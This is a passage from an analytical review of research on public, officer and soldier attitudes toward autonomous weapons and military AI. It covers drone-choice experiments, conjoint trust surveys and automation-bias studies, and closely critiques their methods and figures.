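Opacity could worsen the problem of blame, because a decision that nobody can explain is hard to judge. One respondent preferred the piloted drone because it was less likely "to perform unexpected actions". But Rosendorf and colleagues did not vary whether the autonomous drone could explain its choices, so their experiment can't show whether an explanation would increase support. Even if it would, an explanation could lead people to accept a bad weapon as well as a good one.

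The evidence that people object because of dignity is also weak. Some critics argue that a machine treats its victims as data points and cannot understand what it means to take a life. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the respondents answered questions about dignity. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link was not significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. It also disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the American population.

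One of the three dignity questions asked whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Someone who agrees with that statement would prefer a human pilot, whatever they think about dignity, so the link may partly come from asking nearly the same thing twice. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the two drones, although 41% thought being killed by the computer program was less ethical. Many people apparently have a moral objection that they don't describe in terms of dignity.

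### Protecting soldiers and matching rivals

People may accept a weapon they dislike if they think their country needs it. Horowitz tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Support rose when Americans read that autonomous weapons would protect US troops, that they would work better than the alternatives, or that other countries or armed groups might develop them. Gallup found a similar shift nine years later when its question mentioned other countries' weapons.

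The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objected to this method in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The argument matters because campaigners use polls to argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Horowitz had concluded that it was too early to say whether they did, because opinion depended on context.

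Carpenter argued that Horowitz had given respondents only reasons to favour the weapons. None read about a machine running out of control or killing civilians. Carpenter also thought that appealing to military advantage tests how easily people will set their conscience aside, rather than what their conscience tells them. When Horowitz made no such appeals, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and the rest were unsure.

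Carpenter added that 50% remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable descriptions. If this figure is comparable with the 48%, the descriptions mostly persuaded people who had been unsure, and few opponents.

Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. Carpenter had already shown that most people started out opposed, and Horowitz wanted to find the limits of that opposition, so he left out a version in which the weapons were worse. He also denied trying to measure the public conscience directly. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, he argued, and a question without context may record an opinion they have barely formed.

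Horowitz's strongest point was that a plain question about autonomous weapons doesn't separate objections to autonomy from objections to weapons. A pacifist, for example, might oppose them only because they are weapons. The later choice between two drones avoided this problem, since both killed people and only one did so autonomously. But Carpenter was right that an experiment with only favourable conditions can't show how opinion would develop in a real debate, where opponents would present unfavourable ones. Horowitz's experiment is good evidence that a perceived need can raise support, but only weak evidence of how much support the weapons would end up with.

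The reasons people give for their support also differ from what affects their choices in experiments. In open-ended survey answers described by Good Authority, a political science site, supporters mostly wrote about protecting their own troops or national security and seldom mentioned foreign civilians. Yet when Americans chose between drones, the risk to Nigerian civilians strongly affected their choice. People may care about civilians but not think of them until a question mentions them.

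### Moral objections that depend on results

Someone might oppose an autonomous weapon for moral reasons because they expect it to kill more civilians, and change their mind if it kills fewer. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) therefore separate whether people hold their view as a moral conviction from whether they care about something inherent in the weapon or about its results. Together, these two distinctions give four kinds of reasoning.

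| | Concern about the weapon itself | Concern about its results |
|---|---|---|
| **Held as a moral conviction** | A machine should never decide to kill | It would be wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians |
| **Not held as a moral conviction** | Armies should keep soldiers in traditional roles | The weapon may not work well enough to justify its cost |

Only people in the right-hand column have a clear reason to change their minds if the weapon performs better. Poll answers from people in the top right cell are easy to misread, because these people may say that autonomous weapons are immoral but still accept one that protects civilians.

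Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme with two surveys in a large American election study. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. These findings fit the experiment with the two drones. They also suggest that some of the 66% of Ipsos opponents who spoke of a moral line may accept a machine that is good enough.

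The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues found a modest link between principled objection and support for an autonomous lethal system. It deliberately measured only principled objection, not opposition that depends on results, so it can't show how much opposition would remain if the weapons became safer.

### Support without trust

People can also support a machine they do not trust. Kreps et al. (2023) called this the "trust paradox" and found strong evidence of it in the United States. It was clearest for AI police surveillance, where support was higher than for other uses and well above trust.

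Several beliefs helped explain the gap. Supporters feared missing out on the technology, expected future versions to be more trustworthy, thought its benefits outweighed its risks, or believed it would make work more efficient. People can hold any of these beliefs without thinking the machine works well today. A voter who doubts an autonomous drone might still want the army to develop it because a rival is doing so, as many of Gallup's respondents apparently did.

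The paradox is less strange because people's support also depends on the alternatives. A person might expect a missile-defence system to fail one time in five and still want it, because the alternative is to let every missile through. People can also trust a weapon without supporting its use. Someone who thinks an autonomous drone would hit the right target may still believe that a person should make the decision. A poll showing 60% support for a weapon is therefore weak evidence of how many people trust it.

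### Films and everyday AI

Few people have seen an autonomous weapon in use, so they may get their expectations from fiction. Young and Carpenter found in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people already worried about AI might be more likely to choose such films, so the link does not prove that the films changed anyone's mind.

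If films have an effect, they could strengthen either kind of objection. A story about a robot that malfunctions and attacks its makers might lead people to expect more errors. A story about a machine that kills efficiently and without pity might convince them that machines shouldn't have the power to kill.

Everyday experience with AI is an equally uncertain explanation. People who use related services tend to be more positive about self-driving cars, but familiarity with AI seems to make little difference to support for its military use. The nine-country survey found that people who see AI as beneficial are more likely to support its military use. This doesn't show that experience with AI increases support, because somebody who uses a chatbot every day may have learned mainly how often it is wrong.

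### Which explanations have the best evidence

Experiments count most in the ranking below if they randomly varied the proposed reason for objecting, used a military case, and found a large effect that recurred in other researchers' studies or in other samples.

| Rank | Explanation | Evidence | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine may kill more civilians | Very large effect in a military experiment, with similar responses in four countries | Competence |
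| 2 | A person should make the decision | Large effects in several experiments, including after a successful strike | Mostly permission |
| 3 | The country has no pressing need for the weapon | Support rises when people read about protecting troops or matching rivals | Neither |
| 4 | People have seen machines make mistakes | Good experiments, but on civilian forecasts | Competence |
| 5 | Machines lack a mind | Strong correlations, but the attempt to make a machine seem more emotional did not raise acceptance | Permission |
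| 6 | Killing by machine violates dignity | A weak correlation that depends on how researchers weight the sample | Permission |
| 7 | Nobody would be accountable | Many people recognise the problem, but reassurance did not change their choice | Either |
| 8 | Films or unfamiliarity make people fearful | Correlations only, and little sign that familiarity matters for military uses | Either |

The preference for a human decision-maker is more widespread than concern about errors, but concern about errors is often stronger. About 87% chose the piloted drone when the risks were equal, yet concern about errors led many people to abandon that preference. Accountability can be either kind of objection. A law that makes the military pay might satisfy someone who only wants compensation for victims, but it might not satisfy someone who thinks a person must answer for every killing.

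In ITIF's February poll, large majorities doubted AI's reliability and wanted a person to make the final decision on lethal force. Proof that a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers would directly address the doubts about reliability. The drone experiment suggests that it would also lead some people to stop insisting on a human decision, but those who object to letting a machine make that decision at all would have no reason to change their minds.

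## What soldiers and officers say

Soldiers may have to work beside autonomous machines, and officers may have to answer for what those machines do. Researchers have surveyed far fewer soldiers and officers than civilians, mostly at military colleges or after exercises, and most of the samples are small. Those surveyed share the public's concern for civilian lives and its preference for human control. They also raise practical doubts that public polls rarely cover, such as whether a machine's battery will last.

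### Senior officers and nine features of an AI system

In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko describes a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army War College and the Naval War College in October 2023. The American military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's 2024 account of the study for West Point's Modern War Institute.

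Each officer read nine scenarios about a major war between the United States and an equally powerful enemy, in which the Army starts using a new AI technology. Nine features varied at random across the scenarios. Four described the technology: where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), its purpose, its precision, and how much control a person kept. Three described results, namely civilian casualties, soldiers saved and the contribution to the mission. The last two were how the technology was regulated and which other country also used it.

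After each scenario, the officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 3, the middle answer, became 0.5. Each marginal mean below is the average rating across all the scenarios that included a given feature.

| Feature of the scenario | Average trust (0 to 1) | Same average on the 1-to-5 scale |
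|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.80 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 3.36 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 | 3.72 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.36 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 | 3.72 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.68 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 | 3.32 |
| Most civilian casualties | 0.47 | 2.88 |

An average of 0.59 means that the typical rating was slightly on the trusting side of neutral, not that 59% of the officers trusted fully autonomous systems. Each figure also averages over the other eight features, so the fully autonomous systems include some that harmed almost no civilians and some that harmed a great many. If Lushenko had left out the worst casualty levels, the other averages in the table would have been higher.

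The differences between averages are therefore more informative than the averages. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, and maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Lushenko describes these effects as changes in the probability of trust, but because trust was rated on a five-point scale, they are changes in the average rating.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that a large gain in precision would roughly make up for the loss of human control. Many civilians similarly switched to the autonomous drone when it was safer. But full autonomy had a larger negative effect (−0.12) when the system carried out strikes, and some officers seemed unwilling to trade human control for precision. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote. Another wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human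 to hold accountable.

The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Lushenko attributes the lower trust to uncertainty about how much oversight is right. The officers may also have seen little point in an AI system that a person has to operate manually.

Civilian casualties had the largest effect. Ratings were 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest (0 to 2). This effect is more than three times that of full autonomy, but it doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control, because the size of an effect depends on the range the researcher chooses. One officer mentioned systems that cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, which suggests that the range was wide. A narrower range would probably have produced a smaller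 effect. The same officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, which raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. But trust was almost as high under US regulation (0.66, against 0.67 under international regulation), and the difference was not statistically significant. The officers seem to have wanted some regulation. A few said in their comments that they preferred the international kind, but the ratings provide little evidence that the officers as a group did.

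This result also makes it unclear whether the ratings measure trust, which Lushenko defines as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A treaty doesn't make a drone more accurate, although officers might take regulation as a sign that somebody has tested the drone. They may instead have been reporting whether they approved of the system. The same could be true of the casualty result, because an officer who learns that a weapon harmed a thousand civilians could call it untrustworthy or wrong to use.

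### Whether the answers are about strategy

Lushenko presents the results as evidence of trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", which includes deliberations about whether to use force abroad. The scenario doesn't fit that description well. The officers read about a technology that an army uses in a war already under way, not software that advises a president or a general on whether to escalate a crisis. The scenario's features include strikes, precision and the number of soldiers saved. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko more accurately describes the same experiment as a study of trust in machines "on the battlefield".

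In the 2026 article, Lushenko argues that the findings are probably "scalable", meaning that officers weigh similar considerations in tactics, campaigns and strategy. One reason offered is that senior officers have to connect all three. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because it didn't vary the level of decision. Lushenko suggests that researchers who disagree could add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

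A separate experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, did vary the level of decision-making. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, assigned officers to one of five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that specified neither the level of decision-making nor the type of oversight.

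Trust was 18.8% lower than in the fifth group for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. But support was highest for tactical AI under machine oversight, at about 6.5% above the fifth group, and officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko compares this gap to the "trust paradox" that Kreps and colleagues found among civilians.

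Officers may still weigh precision or civilian harm the same way at every level, as the "scalable" argument requires. But if their overall trust depends on the level, their ratings of a battlefield technology are a poor guide to how much they would trust an AI adviser in a crisis.

### Australian cadets and robots in the team

The largest military survey, reported in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020), is older. More than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, answered it in early 2019. They said whether they would be willing to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission" at each of four levels of autonomy. This question is closer to trust as an intention than to trust as an attitude.

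When a person controlled every function, 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. That rose to 6% when the robot stayed under human control but could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. The share who were willing or somewhat willing dropped sharply, to 51.7%, when the robot could decide to use force, even in predefined areas and according to its programming.

In Galliott and Wyatt's figures, about 47% of all the trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy alongside a fully autonomous lethal robot. The share was 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force. Only 13.2% of trainees were fully willing. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with such a robot, but this group could be a majority only if it includes those who were unsure.

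The cadets also rated how much various risks and benefits influenced them. Accuracy (86%) and safety (83%) were the risks most often rated important, followed by loss of human control (75.5%). Fewer cadets chose accountability (59.4%), which also had little effect on civilians' choices between drones. Between 83% and 89% considered it important that robots could reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians, but fewer than 12% said the same of enemy combatants. Only 26.5% considered lower costs an important benefit, although defence planners often promote autonomous systems for that reason.

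A few cadets were unwilling to deploy even with robots that resembled equipment already in service, such as remotely operated gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt think the word "robot" may put people off, and recommend training to dispel myths. More training may help, but the survey can't show that the reluctant cadets were mistaken. They had no information about how well the robots worked, and it may be sensible to refuse to go into combat with an untested machine.

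A later chapter on the survey, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2021), concludes that the cadets were open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". That is fairer than describing them as enthusiastic or unwilling. But the survey is seven years old, and the cadets answered it before the war in Ukraine made armed drones a daily part of combat.

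### What soldiers want from the equipment

The US Army's Armaments Center asked soldiers for advice that its engineers could use. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports answers to four questionnaires, collected after exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Most of the soldiers were American. The questionnaires differed greatly in size.

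| Questionnaire | Respondents | What it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 88 | Written opinions and advice for engineers |
| Robots on the battlefield | 140 | Agreement with ten statements |
| AI confidence | 22 | How confident an AI would have to be before the soldier acted |
| AI confidence under different rules for opening fire | 10 | The same, under stricter and looser rules |

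Opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from rejecting them outright to letting the AI identify and attack targets by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for non-lethal tasks such as surveillance and target detection. They expected autonomous weapons to be "force multipliers" that would make a unit deadlier, help it survive and reduce its workload, but did not see the weapons as teammates or substitutes for human fighters.

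This last answer is a reason to doubt the same laboratory's trust scale, on which soldiers compared an AI with a "battle buddy". Some of the questions may have made little sense to soldiers who don't think of a machine as a possible buddy.

Many of the soldiers' worries had nothing to do with AI. They mentioned malfunctions, bad weather, short battery life and lost network connections, as well as the machine's inability to adapt to surprises. Mezzacappa and colleagues point out that soldiers judge a weapon as a whole, so they would not trust a robot that broke down in mud, even if it was excellent at recognising targets. A general question about trust in "AI" would not capture this, because a soldier could trust the software but not the vehicle.

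Some soldiers also said they would need to stay near the system and watch it closely to be sure it worked, which conflicts with the hope that it would reduce their workload. A robot that needs constant watching may occupy a soldier who would otherwise be fighting, so its practical value depends on whether people can supervise it less as they gain experience with it.

In its two smallest questionnaires, the laboratory also asked soldiers how much confidence an AI would have to report before they took action. One covered three possible targets (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages between finding a target and attacking it. The answers were at least 60% and averaged 70% to 80%.

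These figures come from groups of 22 and 10 people. If the answers in each group had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the larger group and 11 for the smaller one, even if the laboratory had picked the soldiers at random. An average of 75% among ten soldiers would then be compatible with a true average from 64% to 86%. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution, and an army should not base a firing rule on these answers.

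The threshold refers to the AI's reported confidence, which may differ from its accuracy. An AI that reports 75% confidence is right three times in four only if its confidence is well calibrated. Even then, soldiers who acted on every such report would be wrong a quarter of the time. In their written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and in some cases 100% for identifying civilians and friendly forces. The lower average threshold may partly reflect the early stages of an attack, when acting might only mean taking a closer look.

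### A rival's weapons as a reason

Finnish officers also argued that Finland should use military AI because it had to keep up with technology and because adversaries, above all Russia, already used AI. This was one of the main arguments for AI in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026), which surveyed 134 officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, most of whom had 10 to 15 years of service.

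The officers generally supported AI for demanding tasks if people stayed involved in decisions. Many said they could rely directly on an AI's picture of the battlefield if the system was well tested and they understood how it worked. Others didn't trust such systems yet but expected to in future. Several thought the AI's picture could be better than one made by people, but still wanted a person to interpret it.

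Support for wide use was stronger in autumn 2025, when most answers opposed restricting AI to routine data collection. Different officers take the course each time, so the increase does not show that anyone changed their mind. The officers were also asked to assume that the use was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This removed two possible objections and probably made the answers more favourable.

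In Lushenko's conjoint experiment, by contrast, officers' trust in the technology did not differ significantly according to whether China, Russia or an American ally also used it. The two results are compatible, since officers, like civilians, can want a weapon to match a rival's without trusting it more. One American officer thought Chinese use should reduce trust, since China might also have developed countermeasures.

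Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. The officers drew on largely the same considerations as the Americans when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. This is some evidence that the American results are not unique to the US military. But Britain is a close ally whose officers often train and fight with Americans, so the study provides little evidence about officers in China or Russia.

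### How military answers compare with civilian ones

The surveys show no sign that soldiers are much keener on military AI than civilians. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the American public in the nine-country survey rated an autonomous lethal system 0.55 and satellite image analysis 0.70, while the war-college officers rated full autonomy 0.59 and intelligence collection 0.68. The comparison is rough, because the public rated how appropriate one use was, while the officers rated their trust in systems with many randomly combined features.

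The Australian figures are also hard to compare. In a 2019 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Galliott and Wyatt cite, 59% of Australians opposed autonomous weapons and 16% supported them. About 47% of the cadets were unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous lethal robot. Someone can support the weapons but be unwilling to deploy with one, or oppose them and deploy anyway because it is their job.

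Regulation may matter more to officers than to the public. It clearly raised the officers' trust, whereas Kreps and colleagues found, according to Lushenko, that it made little difference to the public's support for AI. Officers learn the laws of war and can be punished for breaking them. Rules therefore protect them as well as civilians, because an officer who uses an approved system has some defence if it fails.

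Differences within the military may be as large as those between soldiers and civilians. Lushenko recounts a 2017 study by Macdonald and Schneider, which found that American personnel who coordinate air strikes with ground forces preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. People who depend on a machine and people who operate it have different evidence about how well it works and different reasons to defend it.

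### Junior and senior ranks

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. According to the Modern War Institute article, the students trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

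Each scenario specified how precise the system was, so the cadets seem to have accepted a known risk of error in return for success rather than overestimated the machines. Senior officers may weigh that risk more heavily because they have seen the consequences of mistakes or would have to answer for them.

Age alone is a poor explanation, because the cadets also had lower rank, less experience and no operational responsibility, and one survey can't separate the effects of these from those of generation. If experience makes officers more cautious, today's cadets will become more cautious as they gain it, but they may not if their trust in AI comes from growing up with computers. Research mentioned in the 2026 article suggests that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI, which fits the Australian cadets better than the American ones.

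*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) addresses the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Lushenko and Sparrow discussed their work with the philosopher Adam Henschke in a US Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, where Lushenko said that cadets "can be trained" to trust and support AI that directs soldiers in battle. The best evidence for this claim would be a comparison of cadets before and after training.

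Sparrow gave a reason not to defer to the young even if they do trust AI more. People who grow up with a technology may have learned that the old fears about it were silly, or the fears may have been right and those people may no longer notice what they have lost.

These surveys include little about sergeants, who advise junior officers and strongly influence how a unit uses its equipment. Galliott and Wyatt recommend surveying them next. Even if an army's generals and cadets accept a new robot, its experienced soldiers could still choose not to use it.

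### Pressure to give the right answer

Soldiers may say what they think their superiors want to hear, and officers who hope for promotion have little reason to call a technology useless if the military favours it. Lushenko expects this pressure to be strong in armed forces, where leaders set the culture and many of them call AI decisive for future wars. He said on the podcast that senior officers had learned to support capabilities they didn't trust.

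But the pressure can also lower the trust that officers report. Officers learn that they must protect civilians, obey the law and take responsibility for the use of force. Those who want to sound professional might therefore say they distrust a machine that acts alone, regardless of how they would use one in battle. The bias could raise reported trust in AI generally while lowering it for full autonomy, so adjusting every score in the same direction would not correct for it.

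Some respondents may have been polite, and others may have used the chance to complain. Conjoint experiments reduce this problem, because an officer who rates a scenario with nine features doesn't reveal which one determined the answer. Lushenko also removed identifying details from the data. But Lushenko teaches at one of the two colleges, and the Finnish officers answered on a teaching platform during their course. The Armaments Center's soldiers knew that their answers would go to people developing the weapons.

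The results also depend on who chose to answer. In Finland, 69% of the invited officers took part, a good rate for a survey of this kind. Lushenko's war-college respondents were a convenience sample, as the Modern War Institute article acknowledges, so officers with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. The experiment can still show how features affected the people who took part, but its averages are not estimates for the whole officer corps.

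### Judging a description and using a machine

A survey gives officers information they would struggle to get in war. Lushenko's respondents read that a system had maximum precision and could take this as fact. An officer in the field has to judge a system's precision from tests, rumours and a few encounters, perhaps while an enemy is trying to deceive the system. Officers who respond sensibly to an accurate description in a survey may therefore still misjudge a real system.

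The soldiers in the Armaments Center survey seemed aware of this. They wanted to know how often a system had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and how it told friend from foe. They most valued direct experience with a system in varied and difficult conditions, followed by reports from other soldiers with that experience. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that future surveys should ask soldiers about particular systems they have used, so that the answers rely less on "abstract theoretical speculations".

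Lushenko argues that the conjoint results contradict the view that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems when answering a survey. But deference is a behaviour, and an officer who calmly rates a fully autonomous weapon at 2 out of 5 might still accept its advice when tired, frightened and short of time. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

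Questionnaires could also overstate how much people would rely on a system, since someone who rates it highly might still ignore it when making an important decision. A project described by the Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations, where they made moral decisions about lethal force with help from an AI, and recorded what they chose. Its findings suggest that people may not always take the AI's information into account.

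## Experiments on following a machine's advice

A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick set the pattern for research on following a machine's advice. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

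In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka writes that the aid gave six wrong instructions and the students followed 3.9 of them on average (65%). The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.2 (3%).

Yet the students with the aid did better overall because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for the other students. Whether an air force should accept this trade-off depends on which errors do the most harm, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

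On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They therefore trusted the aid too little in general but relied on it too much when the gauges contradicted it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two ways of making such errors. In weak automation bias, people follow a machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Skitka's error counts don't distinguish the two, because students who never looked at the gauge pressed the same button as students who read it but deferred to the aid.

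### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) applied the method to a military task. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea.

Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep their answer or change it. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others read that it was still being tested. The advice was right half the time, at random,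 however the adviser was described.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know most rely on it about as much as they should. The researchers combined measures of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index of "AI background". The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after advice from the AI.

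| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These rates look low because they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. If people changed their answers only when the AI contradicted them, a rate of 25% means they did so in about half of all disagreements. At the two ends of the combined index, they changed their answers in about 40% and 32% of disagreements.

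The rise and fall fit the theory, but Horowitz and Kahn's labels for the two ends are less well supported. They describe people with the least background as averse to algorithms and people with the most as well calibrated, although the most experienced group changed their answers even less often. The rates combine changes toward right advice with changes toward wrong advice, so a low rate could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

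Horowitz and Kahn's evidence on accuracy is more helpful. Among people who had done badly when practising the task, they compared changes from a wrong answer to a right one with changes from right to wrong. Corrections made up about 50% of these changes at the lowest level of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest. But few participants had much background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The 70% figure therefore depends on a small and unusual group.

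Most participants were also very bad at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 aircraft correctly identified out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow AI advice that might be more accurate, and nothing in the later rounds showed participants that the advice was no more accurate than guessing. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

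The effect of labelling the adviser as a machine varied with how much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone. Participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the testing had been extensive, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced person.

Participants with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested, but the description made little difference to those with below-average trust. If soldiers react the same way, good test results will mainly reassure those who already trust AI.

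### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds of the ten.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
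| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The second and third rows describe the same behaviour, but the second row's rates are based on all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Each cadet played five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice in each. That should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The advice was wrong in about half of the 516, or 258, and 20 errors in 258 rounds is 7.8%.

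The 8.3% estimate comes from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. It is the better measure of how readily cadets followed bad advice, because it doesn't depend on how often the experimenters had the AI give wrong advice. Its 95% confidence interval is fairly wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%, but doesn't overlap with the civilians' interval of 15.0% to 21.3%.

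Even these figures may understate the difference between cadets and civilians. Participants whose first answer was wrong could not be swayed by wrong advice, because it matched the answer they had already given. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times among cadets and 414 times among civilians. Cadets would have switched to the wrong answer in about 10% of those cases and civilians in about 35%. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

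The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals don't fit this. The AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 of the easier rounds. If the cadets' first answers were wrong 23% of the time, as they were during practice, this advice would have contradicted them only about 59 times, yet the paper counts 229 cases of aversion.

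Most of those 229 cases must therefore be rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it, which isn't aversion. Both groups have rates near 45% mainly because about half of the advice was right and people seldom changed their answers after receiving it. The study provides no good evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms and that aversion was more common than automation bias.

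The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often participants changed their answers after advice, without explaining the difference. The summary tables give 14% of rounds for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The table figures are safer to quote, because the tables include the number of rounds covered and the 23% matches the figure for the full nine-country sample.

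Only the second set compares different advisers, so it can still show relative differences between them. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%, compared with 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between advisers. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but in this experiment the "tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest. Relying on such descriptions would be sensible if they were reliable, so an army whose officers respond strongly to them needs its claims about testing to be true.

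### What the cadets thought of AI

The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the civilians were. The next table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
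| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

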